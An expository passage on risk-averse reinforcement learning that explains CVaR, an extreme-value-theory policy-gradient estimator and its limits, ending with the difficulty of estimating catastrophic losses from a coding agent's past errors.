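Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually maximises the average reward. It can instead minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, with α close to 1. The simplest estimate averages the largest losses observed so far, but there are too few of them for it to be accurate. Suppose the total loss from an attempt has the running insurer's Pareto distribution and α is 0.9999. The true CVaR is about 63. With 1,000 attempts, the simple estimate is the largest loss observed, which has a median of about 21.

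Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use the same tail approximation as McNeil did for fire losses. They choose a threshold v, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed it, and estimate

CVaR ≈ v + (σ/(1−ξ)) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), where s = P(X > v)/(1−α).

The algorithm changes each of the agent's parameters slightly, estimates the CVaR again, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. It repeats the fit at every step because the distribution of costs changes with the agent's behaviour. It uses a statistical test to choose the threshold, and if no threshold fits well, it uses the simple estimate instead. Davar and colleagues found that their method did better than the simple estimate in simulations. They also applied it to hedging a financial option.

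The method needs data on many large losses, so it suits problems with a good simulator. The shape parameter ξ is also as hard to estimate here as it was for the Danish fires. More seriously, the fit assumes that extreme losses follow the same pattern as the large ones already seen. If a coding agent has only deleted temporary files by mistake, those losses give almost no information about how much damage deleting the company's database would do. *R-BED* recommends using a tail measure such as CVaR only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and stress scenarios otherwise. For most agents today, that means considering what would happen if one action destroyed everything the agent could reach.
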